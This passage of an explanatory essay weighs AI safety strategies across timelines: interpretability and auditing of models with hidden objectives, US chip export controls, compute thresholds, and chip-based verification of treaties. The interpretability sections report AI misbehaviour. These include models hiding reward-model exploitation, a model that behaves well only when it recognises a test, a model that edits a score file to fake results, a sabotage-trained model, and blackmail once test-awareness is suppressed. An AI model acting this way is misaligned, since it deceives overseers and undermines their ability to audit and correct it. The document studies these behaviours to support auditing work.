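A few days after the DeepMind announcement, Leo Gao's *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* (2025) defended the goal of full understanding. Gao expects AGI to look very different from current models, so he wants knowledge that will still apply to it. Someone who understands why a safety method works has a better chance of predicting which changes would break it than someone who knows only that it works. This argument is strongest if AGI arrives late, which is also when Ord's nearsightedness is strongest.

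Gao also thinks the field is making progress. In 2022, researchers explained a simple language behaviour with a circuit of more than two dozen attention heads, the parts of a model that move information between words. Together, those heads had over 1,500 channels. Gao and his colleagues can now explain behaviours of roughly similar complexity with about half a dozen channels and neurons, and a person can often understand the whole circuit in a day. However, they trained new models to be easy to interpret, which is much less demanding than explaining a model that a company already uses. Gao admits that every existing technique scores zero on the strictest tests anyone has devised. His plan also depends on a long series of steps. He hopes to build an interpretable version of GPT-1, OpenAI's small language model of 2018, and to learn from it how to build an interpretable GPT-2.

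One commenter on Gao's essay doubts that the goal makes sense. Models absorb more of the world's detail than any person can hold. Even an answer to one narrow question needs an argument that nothing elsewhere in the model undermines it. Models also show *self-repair*: when researchers disable one part, others compensate, so it is hard to tell what the disabled part did. The commenter still wants this work in the overall mix, because many of the approaches seem more likely to apply to very different systems.

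Another commenter argues that simpler tools could stop working because people use them, which may be the best argument for ambitious work. If developers train a model until a deception probe no longer detects anything, they may get an honest model or one whose deception the probe can't detect. Developers can slow this down by using the probe only to compare finished models, but that still favours models whose deception it misses. With a deeper understanding of the model, they might find the cause of the deception and correct it directly.

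People also disagree about whether researchers should plan around deadlines at all. A reader of the Alignment Forum version of *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* argues that open-ended curiosity drives the most important discoveries, and that Newton and Darwin could not have foreseen the practical uses of their work. Someone else replies that nearly all progress comes from small improvements. The DeepMind team accepts that some of the field should follow its curiosity, but suspects that too many researchers already do, because they enjoy that kind of work most.

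Ord's discount for slow projects can be used to estimate how valuable a breakthrough would have to be. Suppose full understanding has a 1 in 10 chance of being possible and would take until spring 2035. On Ord's forecast, it would come before transformative AI about 65% of the time. To be equally worth pursuing, it would have to be $1/(0.65 \times 0.1)$, or about 15, times as valuable as a tool that is certain to work today. That is plausible for something that would let people verify an AI's goals. But the 1 in 10 is a guess, and the required multiple is considerably higher on Lifland and colleagues' forecast. Useful results along the way would lower the multiple.

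### Auditing models with planted problems

Anthropic has tested interpretability by giving models known faults and asking people to find them. *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism* (Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) describes the 2025 *auditing game*, in which four teams investigated a model with a hidden objective. Its developers had trained it to exploit the biases of reward models, the systems that score a model's answers during training, and to conceal that it was doing so. Amodei reports that more than one team found the problem, and that some used interpretability tools productively.

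The DeepMind team points out that a small fraction of the documents in the investigators' training data were obviously suspicious, so some solutions amounted to a sophisticated text search. That made the game easier than a real audit in an important way, because a model whose faults arose by accident might have no such documents to find. Anthropic researchers later built AI agents to play the same game. *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* lists interpretability tools and a search of the training data as the two keys to winning, which doesn't settle how well the tools would work without the search.

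*AuditBench* (2026) is a broader test, with 56 models that each have one of 14 hidden behaviours. It compares how well an AI agent uncovers these behaviours with different tools, some of which only change the prompts while others read or alter the model's activations. A tool that does well by itself may help much less once an agent has to choose when to use it and interpret its output, so developers can't judge an audit by the quality of its tools alone.

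Another approach is to compare a model with its earlier version. One method in *Auditing LLMs for Hidden Behaviors using Model Diffing* (2026) examines how further training changed the model's internal numbers. Deliberately implanted behaviours are concentrated in a single dominant direction of change, which makes them easier to isolate. Faults that emerge gradually over a long training run may be more spread out.

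### Use in real releases

Interpretability has also helped with models that companies were about to release. Before Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025, the model's rate of bad behaviour on existing alignment tests fell to 0%. It had become much better at recognising tests and behaved well in them. When Anthropic researchers subtracted a direction in its activations associated with being tested, the rate rose to about 8%. The direction came from a single pair of contrasting prompts, and sparse autoencoders did no better. Nanda's talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* (2025) uses this case to argue for simple methods.

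The 8% could be misleading if the removed direction also contained something that kept the model honest, because removing it would then have caused some of the bad behaviour instead of revealing it. The DeepMind team doesn't think this happened, but considers it important to check. Either way, the 0% was not good evidence that the model was safe, and Anthropic learned this before release.

In July 2026 Anthropic researchers published a more general tool. Gurnee and colleagues, in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, looked for activations that make a model more likely to say a particular word at some later point, even if it never does. For each layer $\ell$, they calculate how a small change in the activations there affects the final layer, at the current position in the text and every later one:

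$$J_\ell=\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final},t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}}\right],\qquad t'\ge t$$

Here $h_{\ell,t}$ is the list of activations at layer $\ell$ and position $t$, and the average runs over positions in 1,000 prompts. Averaging removes effects specific to one prompt and leaves a general tendency to put the concept into words. To read a new activation, they multiply it by $J_\ell$ and apply the model's last step, which turns the result into a ranked list of words. They call this tool the *Jacobian lens*, after the mathematical name for such a table of derivatives.

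Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) describes a simple test in which researchers asked Claude how many legs the animal that spins webs has. The word "spider" appeared in the lens, although it was in neither the question nor the answer. When they replaced the "spider" pattern with the one for "ant", the model answered 6 instead of 8, so the pattern helped determine the answer. When they removed the most active patterns of this kind, the model still wrote fluently, but its performance on multi-step reasoning fell almost to zero.

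The lens then revealed evidence of misbehaviour. In the audit of Claude Opus 4.6 before its release, the model was supposed to improve a system's performance score but instead edited the file that recorded it. The lens showed "manipulation" as the model typed the false values. In a model that researchers had trained to sabotage code, the lens showed "secretly" and "fraud" even on ordinary requests where the output looked unremarkable. Sonnet 4.5 never attempted blackmail in a scenario staged to tempt it, and the lens showed "fake" and "fictional" as the model read the prompt. When researchers switched those patterns off, the model sometimes threatened blackmail, though the same doubt about side effects applies.

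Gurnee and colleagues call the lens imperfect. Its basic form covers only concepts that match a single entry in the model's vocabulary, and its output is mostly unreadable in the first third of the layers. Almost all the evidence about audits comes from Anthropic's work on its own models. Anthropic has released the code, and Hugging Face's *J-Space* reproduces a small example on an open model. This shows that outsiders can use the method, but it doesn't show how often the method would catch a real problem.

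These results fall short of Amodei's target, which was to reliably detect most problems. The findings from real releases are striking, but they are individual cases. To measure reliability, a developer would need to know how many faults the tools missed and how often they raised false alarms. *AuditBench* can help measure this for planted faults, but faults that arise in ordinary training may look different. Anthropic has almost no time left if "by 2027" means before the year begins, and about a year if it means by the end of 2027. It looks unlikely to reach the full target either way, though it now uses its tools to help check new models.

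### What survives a new kind of model

The most specific results lose their value fastest. A probe fitted to one model generally won't work on its successor, because the same positions in the new model hold different information. Researchers who have kept the labelled examples can use them to fit a new probe, so the examples may stay useful for longer than the original probe.

Methods last longer, but they don't always transfer well. DuPlessie (2026), in *Dead Feature Counts in Sparse Autoencoders Predict Underlying Deep Q Networks’ Effectiveness*, applied sparse autoencoders to a small system that learns to act by trial and error instead of by predicting text, and found several features that people could understand but also many "dead" features that never became active. The Jacobian lens translates a model's activations into the model's vocabulary, so it might reveal much less about a system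 whose reasoning has little connection with words.

General insights have the best record of staying useful. Superposition has remained relevant for years across different designs. *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* cites the discovery of induction heads, circuits that find an earlier occurrence of a pattern and continue it the same way. That work led to better *state space models*, a different design that carries forward a running summary of the text. So knowledge about one architecture can help people understand or improve another. The example also shows that interpretability can make AI more capable, which may bring the deadline closer.

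Some future designs are still too unclear to study. Today, researchers can often learn a lot by reading a model's written reasoning, as they did with Gemini, but a future model might reason in lists of numbers that it never turns into text. The DeepMind team thinks detecting deception in such a model is extremely important, but mostly prefers to wait because it is so unsure what the model would look like. Otherwise, the team considers studying the most advanced current models a fairly robust strategy, because researchers can adapt as the models change. That seems right if advanced AI arrives soon, but if it arrives in 2045, the strategy depends on researchers updating their work for two decades.

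### Whether the tools can keep up with a fast takeoff

If AI companies produce a new generation of models every month, a method is useful only if people can apply it to each model within days. Steering a model away from recognising tests took one pair of prompts. The Jacobian lens takes 1,000 prompts, and DeepMind's probes took about 4,000 labelled examples. All three are probably quick enough. Sparse autoencoders need a lot of training before people can use them, and tracing circuits by hand would be much too slow.

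Interpreting the results could take longer than producing them. In one project on the assistant character that language models adopt, researchers spent a month or two trying ideas before they found something they could test. If a takeoff produced a new model each month, the model they were studying would be out of date by then. AI agents could speed up the search, but people would need some way to trust the agents' reports.

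For these reasons, near-term tools and basic science are valuable in different scenarios.

| | Near-term tools, such as probes and audits | Basic science, such as full explanations of small models |
|---|---|---|
| Early, fast | High for tools that developers already use, if they act on the results; little for a project that needs more than a few months | Close to zero, unless AI systems can finish the work very quickly |
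| Early, slow | Highest, because the models resemble today's and there is time to correct faults | Low at first, rising if the takeoff lasts many years |
| Late, fast | Low for tools fitted to the models of 2026; moderate for datasets, methods and auditing experience | Highest, because people will have to rely on what they understood before takeoff began |
| Late, slow | Moderate, since companies will probably build many tools themselves | High if the work succeeds, though many other researchers will contribute |

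The table assumes researchers keep their near-term tools up to date. In a late scenario, an audit that only its inventors know how to run could be lost when they change jobs. Sheshadri and colleagues released their own version of the model from the auditing game, along with its data, so others could test new techniques on it. Such releases take little work compared with the original research, and they give people inspecting models in 2035 something to start from.

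## US export controls on AI chips

Since October 2022, the United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China. These controls produce results much sooner than training researchers or explaining how models work, because a developer that can't buy chips this year has fewer to use next year. How long the effect lasts is harder to predict, because better training methods reduce the number of chips a developer needs and China is building its own chip industry. Controls that help if transformative AI arrives in 2028 may therefore do nothing, or even cause harm, if it arrives in 2040.

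### Why governments can control compute

AI developers need compute, data, algorithms and skilled people. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) explains why compute is the easiest of these to control. Large clusters are hard to hide. For example, 20,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips draw more than 25 megawatts before cooling. Officials can count chips and measure their speed, and whoever holds a chip can keep others from using it. But anyone can copy a published algorithm. In the 1970s, the US government tried and failed to restrict access to the RSA encryption algorithm.

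Very few companies make the most advanced chips. In 2024 Nvidia had over 90% of the market for designing data-centre graphics processors, the main type of AI chip. TSMC in Taiwan manufactured most of the world's best AI chips, using machines that print extremely fine circuits with ultraviolet light. Only ASML, in the Netherlands, makes those machines, which took decades and billions of dollars to develop. Governments that can influence these three companies can affect almost every leading AI developer.

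A government can control the supply of chips without knowing what people do with the ones they have. Satellite images can reveal most large data centres, but not which programs they run.

### The controls since 2022

The first rules, in October 2022, covered AI chips and the equipment China would need to make its own. Reuters' *How China got access to Nvidia's AI chips* recounts that a year later the US government extended them to chips Nvidia had designed to fall just below the original limits. The government also stopped sales to the overseas branches of Chinese companies.

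Chinese companies could still rent access to advanced AI chips in other countries. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) describes how Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became some of the largest importers of these chips, as data centres there sold computing time to Chinese customers.

US policy changed direction several times in 2025. In January the Biden administration announced a worldwide licensing system, and in May the Trump administration said it would not enforce that system. Becher (2025), in *Trump Lifted the AI Chip Ban on China*, describes a similar reversal over the H20, a chip Nvidia designed to comply with the limits. The government halted H20 exports to China in April and allowed them again three months later. In December President Trump agreed to sales of the more powerful H200.

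The H200 sales came with conditions, listed in Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026). For example, exports to China could not exceed half the number of chips shipped to American customers, and an independent US laboratory had to test the chips first. By the end of May 2026, the US government had approved exports of nearly 900,000 Nvidia and AMD chips to Chinese companies. But in July a senior US official, Jeffrey Kessler, said only a very small quantity had reached mainland China and Hong Kong, according to Quaggin's *US says Nvidia’s H200 exports to China remain ‘trivial’ despite approvals* (2026).

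This was partly because Beijing also restricted imports, to encourage Chinese companies to use domestic chips. By November, about 600,000 H200s were in Hong Kong without permission to enter the mainland, though several large internet companies had each obtained about 10,000. Nvidia then stopped shipping the H200 to China, without explaining why.

On 19 November 2026 the United States cut off much of Chinese companies' access to rented AI chips, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). Suppliers now need a licence to send advanced chips to any data centre worldwide that gives a Chinese company access to more than a set amount of computing power. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) converts this limit to roughly 750 H100s. Most advanced chips bound for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand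 and Brazil also need licences, unless they are for American companies. Data centres already renting out computing power above the limit to Chinese companies have 90 days to get a licence, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026).

The rule may be open to a legal challenge. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs the controls, used to advise that selling computing time was not an export. BIS had also supported a bill to give it power over remote access, which suggests it thought it needed a new law, as WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) points out.

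Congress may soon make some controls harder for a president to reverse. Eastland reported in early December that congressional leaders had agreed to add three measures to the annual defence bill, which Congress had not yet passed (*US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*). One would block sales to China of Blackwell chips, the generation after the H200, for at least 18 months. The others would tighten controls on chipmaking equipment and require a way to track exported chips.

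### How quickly a compute advantage wears off

Suppose a leading developer trains a model today, and a rival with a tenth as much compute wants to match it. If better methods divide the compute required by $k$ each year, the rival has to wait until the requirement has fallen tenfold. The lag $t$ is given by

$$k^t=10 \quad\Rightarrow\quad t=\frac{\ln 10}{\ln k}$$

Estimates of $k$ vary widely. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) uses a rate of about 3. At that rate, a model that needed 10,000 H100s in 2022 would have needed about 1,000 two years later. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives a range of 2 to 6, and *The Closing Window* (2026) cites estimates from 3 to 60. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) compares individual models and finds annual reductions from 2-fold to 400-fold, with a median of about 10. Its authors call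 this method quite unreliable because they have so little data.

| Yearly reduction, $k$ | Lag from a tenfold compute gap | Origin of the rate |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3.3 years | Low end of the *International AI Safety Report 2026* |
| 3 | 2.1 years | *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* |
| 6 | 1.3 years | High end of the *International AI Safety Report 2026* |
| 10 | 1.0 year | Median in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* |
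| 16 | 0.8 years | A value inside the range in *The Closing Window* |
| 60 | 0.6 years | High end of *The Closing Window* |

The lag may be longer because many efficiency gains seem to depend on having a lot of compute. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) estimates that two changes could account for most of the progress between 2017 and 2023: the switch to the transformer, the design behind today's language models, and a better balance between a model's size and the amount of data it learns from. Both helped large training runs more than small ones, so a rival with few chips would gain less from the same discoveries. At the rate mentioned earlier for small-scale training, 1.5-fold per year, a tenfold gap would last 5.7 years.

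The lag is shorter if the rival keeps getting more chips. The formula holds the rival's compute constant, but the compute used for the largest training runs has grown about fivefold a year. If both the leader and the rival grow at that rate and $k$ is 3, the rival's effective compute increases 15-fold a year and the lag is $\ln 10/\ln 15$ years, or about ten months. If the controls freeze the rival's compute while the leader's grows fivefold, the gap after a year is 50-fold and the lag is about three and a half years. Controls therefore delay a rival much more if they stop its compute from growing than if they keep it at a constant fraction of the leader's.

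All of these figures apply only if the rival learns the new methods as soon as the leader does. If the leader keeps them secret, the lag is longer. AI systems that automate research could also make $k$ much larger than any historical estimate.

The new rental limit will weaken in the same way. If $k$ is 3, then 750 H100s in 2029 will be able to do the work of about 20,000 today, so the government will have to keep lowering the limit to preserve its effect. *The Closing Window* warns that this can't continue forever. If a single consumer graphics card were enough to train a catastrophically dangerous model, controlling large clusters couldn't prevent someone from training one.

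### What the controls have done so far

The best evidence that the controls have some effect is how much effort people put into getting around them. Chinese companies have rented chips in Malaysia, which they would have had little reason to do if they could easily get enough at home. In March 2026, US prosecutors charged three people connected with the server manufacturer Super Micro, including its co-founder, over an alleged scheme to divert about $2.5 billion of technology to China. Whatever the outcome, smuggling could clearly supply large numbers of chips, and nobody knows how many have got through.

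China's production of AI chips has been much smaller than its demand. Kessler told Congress in June 2025 that Huawei, the leading Chinese maker, would produce at most 200,000 AI chips that year. The United States later approved more than four times that many American chips for Chinese companies in six months. Kessler runs the agency responsible for the controls, so he had a reason to give a low estimate of Huawei's output. Huawei had already surprised many observers in 2023 with a phone chip more advanced than they thought China could make.

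Chinese developers have also described chips as a constraint. Liang Wenfeng, the founder of DeepSeek, said in 2024 that his company's problem was the ban on advanced chips, not money. But a developer may blame a chip shortage for weaknesses that have other causes.

In early 2026, Epoch AI estimated that Chinese models had been about seven months behind the best American ones on average since 2023, with gaps of four to fourteen months. A few months earlier, it had estimated that open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, lagged by about three months on average. Many of the best open-weight models are Chinese, so the estimated lag depends on how it is measured.

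Neither lag measures how much the controls achieved. A seven-month lag could come from a tenfold compute gap if effective compute grew 52-fold a year, or from a threefold gap if it grew 6.6-fold. The lag could also have little to do with compute. American developers were ahead before the controls began, and Chinese developers can partly catch up by training their models on American models' answers, which takes far less compute than making the same discoveries themselves. American companies may also keep their best models private for months, which would make the measured lag too short.

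To estimate the effect of the controls, researchers would need to know how large the lag would have been without them. They could compare the growth of Chinese developers' compute before and after October 2022, or compare companies that rented many chips abroad with companies that didn't, but stockpiles and smuggled chips would make either comparison less reliable.

### Whether the controls backfire by 2035

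In the Forethought essay, Ord argues that controls that help if AI arrives soon may have backfired by 2035. They encourage China to build its own chip industry, which would have had 13 years to improve by then. He says the White House considered this when it drafted the controls, but was focused on AI arriving sooner. By 2035 China might also have invaded Taiwan and deprived the West of its biggest source of chips.

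The main reply is that China was working towards independence in chips long before October 2022. Its restrictions on H200 imports support this, since Beijing chose to protect domestic chipmakers even when Washington was willing to allow sales. But four years of American controls may also have convinced Beijing that it couldn't rely on foreign suppliers. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, who has a commercial interest in selling to China, has argued that keeping American companies out helps their Chinese competitors.

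Another reply is that the controls cover chipmaking equipment as well as chips, so they slow the industry they encourage China to build. Someone who accepts Ord's argument could therefore favour strict controls on equipment and looser controls on finished chips. This would keep China dependent on foreign suppliers for longer, but it would also give its developers more compute now.

The disagreement is mostly about how much sooner the controls make China independent of American chips. Suppose China would have had a competitive chip industry by 2036 anyway, and the controls bring that forward to 2033. The controls help if transformative AI arrives before 2033, and do most of their harm if it arrives between 2033 and 2036. If the probability in Ord's forecast rises evenly between the points he gives, the chance of arrival is about 29% in the first period and 13% in the second. But if China would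 otherwise have relied on American chips for decades, the controls could do harm in nearly all of the 71% of cases where transformative AI arrives after 2033. Early arrival is much more likely in the November forecast by Lifland and colleagues, so the possible harm after 2033 matters less.

China's becoming independent in chips could matter more if advanced AI arrives late than the current chip gap does if it arrives early. Forethought expects that if AI arrives late, progress is more likely to depend on making many more chips, rather than only on better software. China may be better than the United States at expanding industrial production quickly.

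### When compute moves from training to use

Export controls restrict chips, but several AI laws apply to models trained with more than a certain amount of compute. The EU's AI Act sets a threshold of $10^{25}$ arithmetic operations. A 2023 US executive order, which President Trump has since revoked, used $10^{26}$. These thresholds let regulators concentrate on a few powerful models.

Ord (2025), in *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance*, argues that this approach could fail if developers improve their models by giving them more *inference* compute, the compute a model uses while it works on a task. A model might write a much longer chain of reasoning, for instance, or try many answers and choose the best. He suggests a rule of thumb:

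$$\log_{10}(\text{effective compute})=\log_{10}(\text{training compute})+0.7\log_{10}(\text{increase in inference})$$

For example, a developer could train a model with $10^{24}$ operations, well below both thresholds, then run it with 10,000 times the usual inference compute. The formula gives $24+0.7\times4=26.8$, so the model would perform about as well as one trained with $6\times10^{26}$ operations and run with the usual inference compute.

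Extra inference compute helps most with long problems whose answers people can check, such as mathematics and programming, and many methods stop improving after a certain amount. But a dangerous task might need only a little of a company's total compute, so the company could use vastly more inference compute than usual on that task alone.

Regulators could add inference to the threshold, but the same model would then be above the limit in one use and below it in another. They would be regulating dangerous uses instead of dangerous models, which is harder. Ord suggests a lower training threshold for models trained to use a lot of inference, though that would be more complicated and less clear-cut. *Beyond Training* (2026) finds that researchers increasingly see training thresholds as still useful for a first screen but not enough on their own.

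Inference scaling has mixed effects on export controls. It makes chips more important after training, because a country that copied or stole a leading model would still need chips to run it. Ord calculates that if each copy needs 100 times as much inference compute, a developer can run only 1% as many copies on the same chips. But developers can spread inference across many locations more easily than training. A Chinese company might rent 700 H100s from each of several unconnected data centres, which would be awkward for training one huge model but much less so for running many copies of an existing one.

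Developers can also use inference during training, as DeepMind did with AlphaGo Zero, its Go-playing system. A simple model searched through many possible moves to find better ones than it would have picked immediately. DeepMind then trained a new version to imitate those choices without the search, and repeated the process many times. If language-model developers can do the same, much of the extra compute will return to the training stage. A threshold could still cover these models if regulators counted the compute used to produce the training examples, but Ord thinks the process might also lead to a form of recursive self-improvement.

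### Whose safety a lead serves

Even if the controls keep American developers ahead, they may not make anyone safer. The usual safety argument is that a leader can slow down near the most dangerous stage without letting a less careful rival overtake it. Bostrom's late pause is one way to use such a lead. In the example where both countries' compute grows fivefold a year, a tenfold compute gap would allow a pause of about ten months. That is long enough for some of the pauses in Bostrom's model, but not for those that last several years.

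But a company also competes with others in its own country. If Anthropic is seven months ahead of every Chinese developer and one month ahead of OpenAI, export controls don't let it pause for seven months unless OpenAI pauses too. The lead over China is much more useful if the US government makes all the leading American developers slow down together.

People also disagree about who should lead. Forethought counts greater Chinese influence as a loss in its estimates, but people in countries without a leading AI company may worry more that either the United States or China will gain overwhelming power. Export controls can make that more likely by concentrating compute in fewer countries. They can also increase international tension. If this makes a US-China agreement less likely, the controls could increase the risk of a takeover by misaligned AI, which would harm people in both countries.

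The US government's stated aims for the controls are mainly military and economic. BIS (2026) says the remote-access rule protects national security and American technological leadership. A control designed for those aims may also give developers time for safety work, but it does not require them to use the time that way.

### Value in the four combinations

The controls have the most predictable effect if AI arrives early and takeoff is fast. They are already in force, and a rival with far fewer chips might not catch up before takeoff ends. The number of AI researchers each developer could run would also depend on its chips, so a tenfold compute gap could become a tenfold gap in research labour. This large effect improves safety only if the leader uses its advantage to be careful. Otherwise, the controls mainly determine which country faces the danger first and make it easier for a small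 group there to gain extreme power.

If advanced AI comes soon but develops gradually, a lead of a year or two is worth less, because rivals can catch up during the takeoff. Governments would have time to tighten the controls as the compute needed for advanced AI fell, or to offer to relax them in return for a safety agreement. China would have more reason to accept such an offer if it still depended on foreign chips. Tracking built into exported chips might also help each side check that the other was keeping the agreement.

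If advanced AI arrives late, the lag caused by today's chip restrictions will have disappeared long before then. The remaining effect will depend on China's chip industry and on whether the United States has maintained its controls, which it loosened three times in 2025. If AI arrives late and then advances quickly, the controls could be harmful, since China might enter the takeoff with a large chip industry that the controls had encouraged it to build and that the United States could no longer restrict.

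If advanced AI comes late and gradually, both countries have more time to correct mistakes. The United States could replace controls that had stopped working, and China's independence from US chips would matter less if the two countries had already agreed on common limits. But by then the United States would have lost much of its power to enforce those limits by withholding chips, so both countries would need another reason to keep to them.

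## Checking an international AI agreement through chips

A government that limits its own AI developers takes a risk if it can't tell whether its rivals are doing the same. A lasting agreement between the United States and China would therefore need *verification*, or ways for each country to check that the other is keeping its promises. Chips are the most practical thing to check, for the same reasons that they are the easiest part of AI to control. Export controls take effect within months and then wear off. The strongest verification tools, by contrast, would do nothing for years, but could then support successive agreements for as long as advanced AI needs large numbers of chips.

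### Finding the chips

*What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) proposed an early plan that later researchers have built on. Chips would occasionally save a copy of a model's *weights*, the numbers that training adjusts. Developers would keep records detailed enough to prove which training run had produced those weights. Governments would monitor the supply of chips so that nobody could build up a large hidden stock. The plan would not cover personal computers, and it would keep companies' models and data private.

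According to *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), inspectors have to confirm both that declared chips were used as their owners say and that there are no large undeclared collections of chips.

The simplest starting point is a register of who owns each AI chip and where it is. Inspectors can test the register by looking for a random sample of its chips. Suppose a country declares 100,000 chips but has secretly moved 5,000 of them elsewhere. If inspectors look for 100 chips chosen at random, the chance that they find all 100 is $0.95^{100}$, or less than 1%. The country could put the chips back before each visit, so inspectors would also need cameras and checks at the doors. Sampling also can't detect chips that were never registered.

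Chips could also report their own location. A server sends a signal to the chip and times the reply. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so if the round trip takes 10 milliseconds, the chip is at most 1,000 kilometres away. Delaying the reply can only make the chip seem farther away. However, each chip proves its identity with a secret digital key, and a cheat who extracts the key can have a different computer reply from where the chip is supposed to be. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart assume that the cheat may be a powerful government with physical access to the chip, and doubt that today's chips are secure enough.

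### Checking what the chips do

Suppose an agreement bans training runs of more than $10^{26}$ operations. An H100 working at 40% of its top speed would need about 70 million hours for such a run, and a country with 100,000 of them has 876 million chip-hours a year. To rule out a banned run, inspectors have to account for about 92% of those chip-hours. If better methods cut the necessary compute by two-thirds the next year, and the limit is lowered to match, inspectors have to account for about 97%. If the country had a million chips, they would have to account for more than 99% even in the first year.

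Inspectors could account for chip-hours by repeating some of the work. They would take the weights saved at one point in a declared training run, carry out the next steps from the developer's records, and compare the result with the next saved copy. They would do this in a data centre that both countries trusted, and report only whether the results matched. But no such data centre exists, and the developer would have to hand over code that its government may regard as a vital secret.

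Inspectors could learn something about what the chips are doing, without seeing the code, by measuring how much power they use. Training might keep chips 40% busy on average and answering users' questions 20%, so training would use more power. But someone hiding a training run could run it at half speed, which would only double the time it took. Scher and Thiergart want hiding a banned run to make it take over 100 times as long. They suggest letting inspectors see the code briefly and record the power use of an approved task, so that inspectors can check later that the power use hasn't changed.

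They are more hopeful about limiting the connections between chips. A data centre could divide its chips into groups of 128, with fast connections inside each group and very slow ones to everything else. The slow connections could carry a model's written answers, but not the much larger updates that chips exchange when they train a model together. Inspectors could check this arrangement with cameras and visits, without seeing any code. The slow connections would also hamper permitted work with images and video, and a new training method that needed less communication could defeat the arrangement.

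The most ambitious proposal is the *flexible hardware-enabled guarantee*, or flexHEG. Each AI chip gets a small, secure companion processor, and both sit in a sealed case that destroys the chip if anyone tampers with the case. This processor can record what the chip does, limit which other chips it communicates with, or stop it when a licence expires. Regulators could update the rules without replacing the hardware, so a system built for one treaty could also work for a later one. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) covers versions that manufacturers build into new chips and versions that technicians add to existing ones.

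Baker and colleagues describe six largely independent layers of verification. Three rely on people and need no new technology: protecting whistleblowers, interviewing staff and ordinary intelligence work. The other three are security features inside chips, devices that intercept the data passing between chips, and sensors that measure things like power use. The researchers found plausible solutions to every technical problem they identified, but many don't exist yet, and nobody has tested them against a determined government.

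### How long the tools would take

Scher and Thiergart published rough estimates of the lead times in November 2024. They assume strong political support, so they count the lead times from when governments decide to act.

| Tool | Works with existing chips? | Estimated lead time |
|---|---|---|
| Register of chips and their owners | Yes | Under 1 year |
| Inspectors who count and identify chips | Yes | Under 1 year |
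| Joint monitoring of everything entering and leaving a data centre | Yes | Under 2 years |
| Comparing power use with that of approved work | Yes, if inspectors see the code briefly | Under 2 years |
| Location checks by timed signals | Perhaps, if their keys are secure | 2 to 4 years |
| Secure processor and sealed case added to a chip | Yes, with physical access | 1 to 3 years |
| New chips with strong built-in security | No | 2 to 5 years, including replacement of most older chips |

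The quick tools need more cooperation than secure hardware, because a country that accepts them has to let foreign inspectors into its data centres and perhaps show them its code. Secure hardware could let the country prove much more while revealing less. Scher and Thiergart think inspectors' access can often substitute for missing technology, so an agreement is probably feasible even at short notice if governments want it enough.

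### From the first design to a working treaty

Here is one possible schedule for new chips, if governments provide the money at the start of 2027.

| Stage | Date |
|---|---|
| Design the secure chip and test it against attack | January 2027 to December 2028 |
| Build the security into every new AI chip | From January 2029 |
| Secure chips make up about 90% of the total | End of 2030 |
| Treaty takes effect | January 2031 if negotiators work in parallel, January 2033 if they start after the chips are in place and take two years |

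The third stage depends on how quickly the world buys chips. If the total supply keeps growing 3.3-fold a year, older chips make up 30% of it after one year ($1/3.3$) and 9% after two. If growth slows to 1.5-fold a year, older chips stay above 10% until the second half of 2034. An agreement that slowed AI could therefore delay its own verification system by reducing demand for new chips. Inspectors would still have to find the older chips after their share falls, because 9% of a huge supply is enough for a very large training run.

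Ord's forecast gives transformative AI about a 20% chance of arriving before January 2031 and a 29% chance before January 2033, so this schedule would be too late in a fifth to a third of cases. If AI better than top experts arrives before 2028, as Lifland and colleagues think it may, engineers would still be designing the chip.

A cheaper early version would consist of a register, inspections, protection for whistleblowers and limits on the connections between chips. If governments agreed to this at the start of 2027, much of it could be working a year later, three years earlier than the secure chips. Ord's forecast implies about a 13% chance that transformative AI arrives in those three years.

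Even a register set up without a treaty would save time later. Suppose a serious accident in January 2029 persuades governments that they need an agreement. At 3.3-fold annual growth, 91% of the chips in existence by then would date from 2027 or 2028. If manufacturers had recorded every sale since January 2027, inspectors would have a starting point for those chips and would have to trace only the other 9% from scratch. Without those records, they would first have to find millions of chips.

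Partial success with secure hardware would be useful too. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) points out that a few prototypes could let countries run safety tests on each other's models and trust the results. Less secure versions could help a government regulate its own companies, which are less able to attack the hardware than a foreign state is.

### Requests and agreements in 2026

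On 28 July 2026, people who build advanced AI asked for tools like these in an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier". The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI* reports that the first signers came from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, and included chief executives and chief scientists. They asked the US government to back international work on the technology and rules that countries would need to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". The letter soon had 1,224 signatures. Mowshowitz (thezvi) points out in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* that the signers were asking for preparation, not a slowdown now. Preparing early suits tools with long lead times, since work that starts after governments decide to slow down may finish too late.

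The letter also reflects a problem that companies can't solve by themselves. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes a growing belief among developers that progress may soon need to slow, but that no company can risk slowing down alone.

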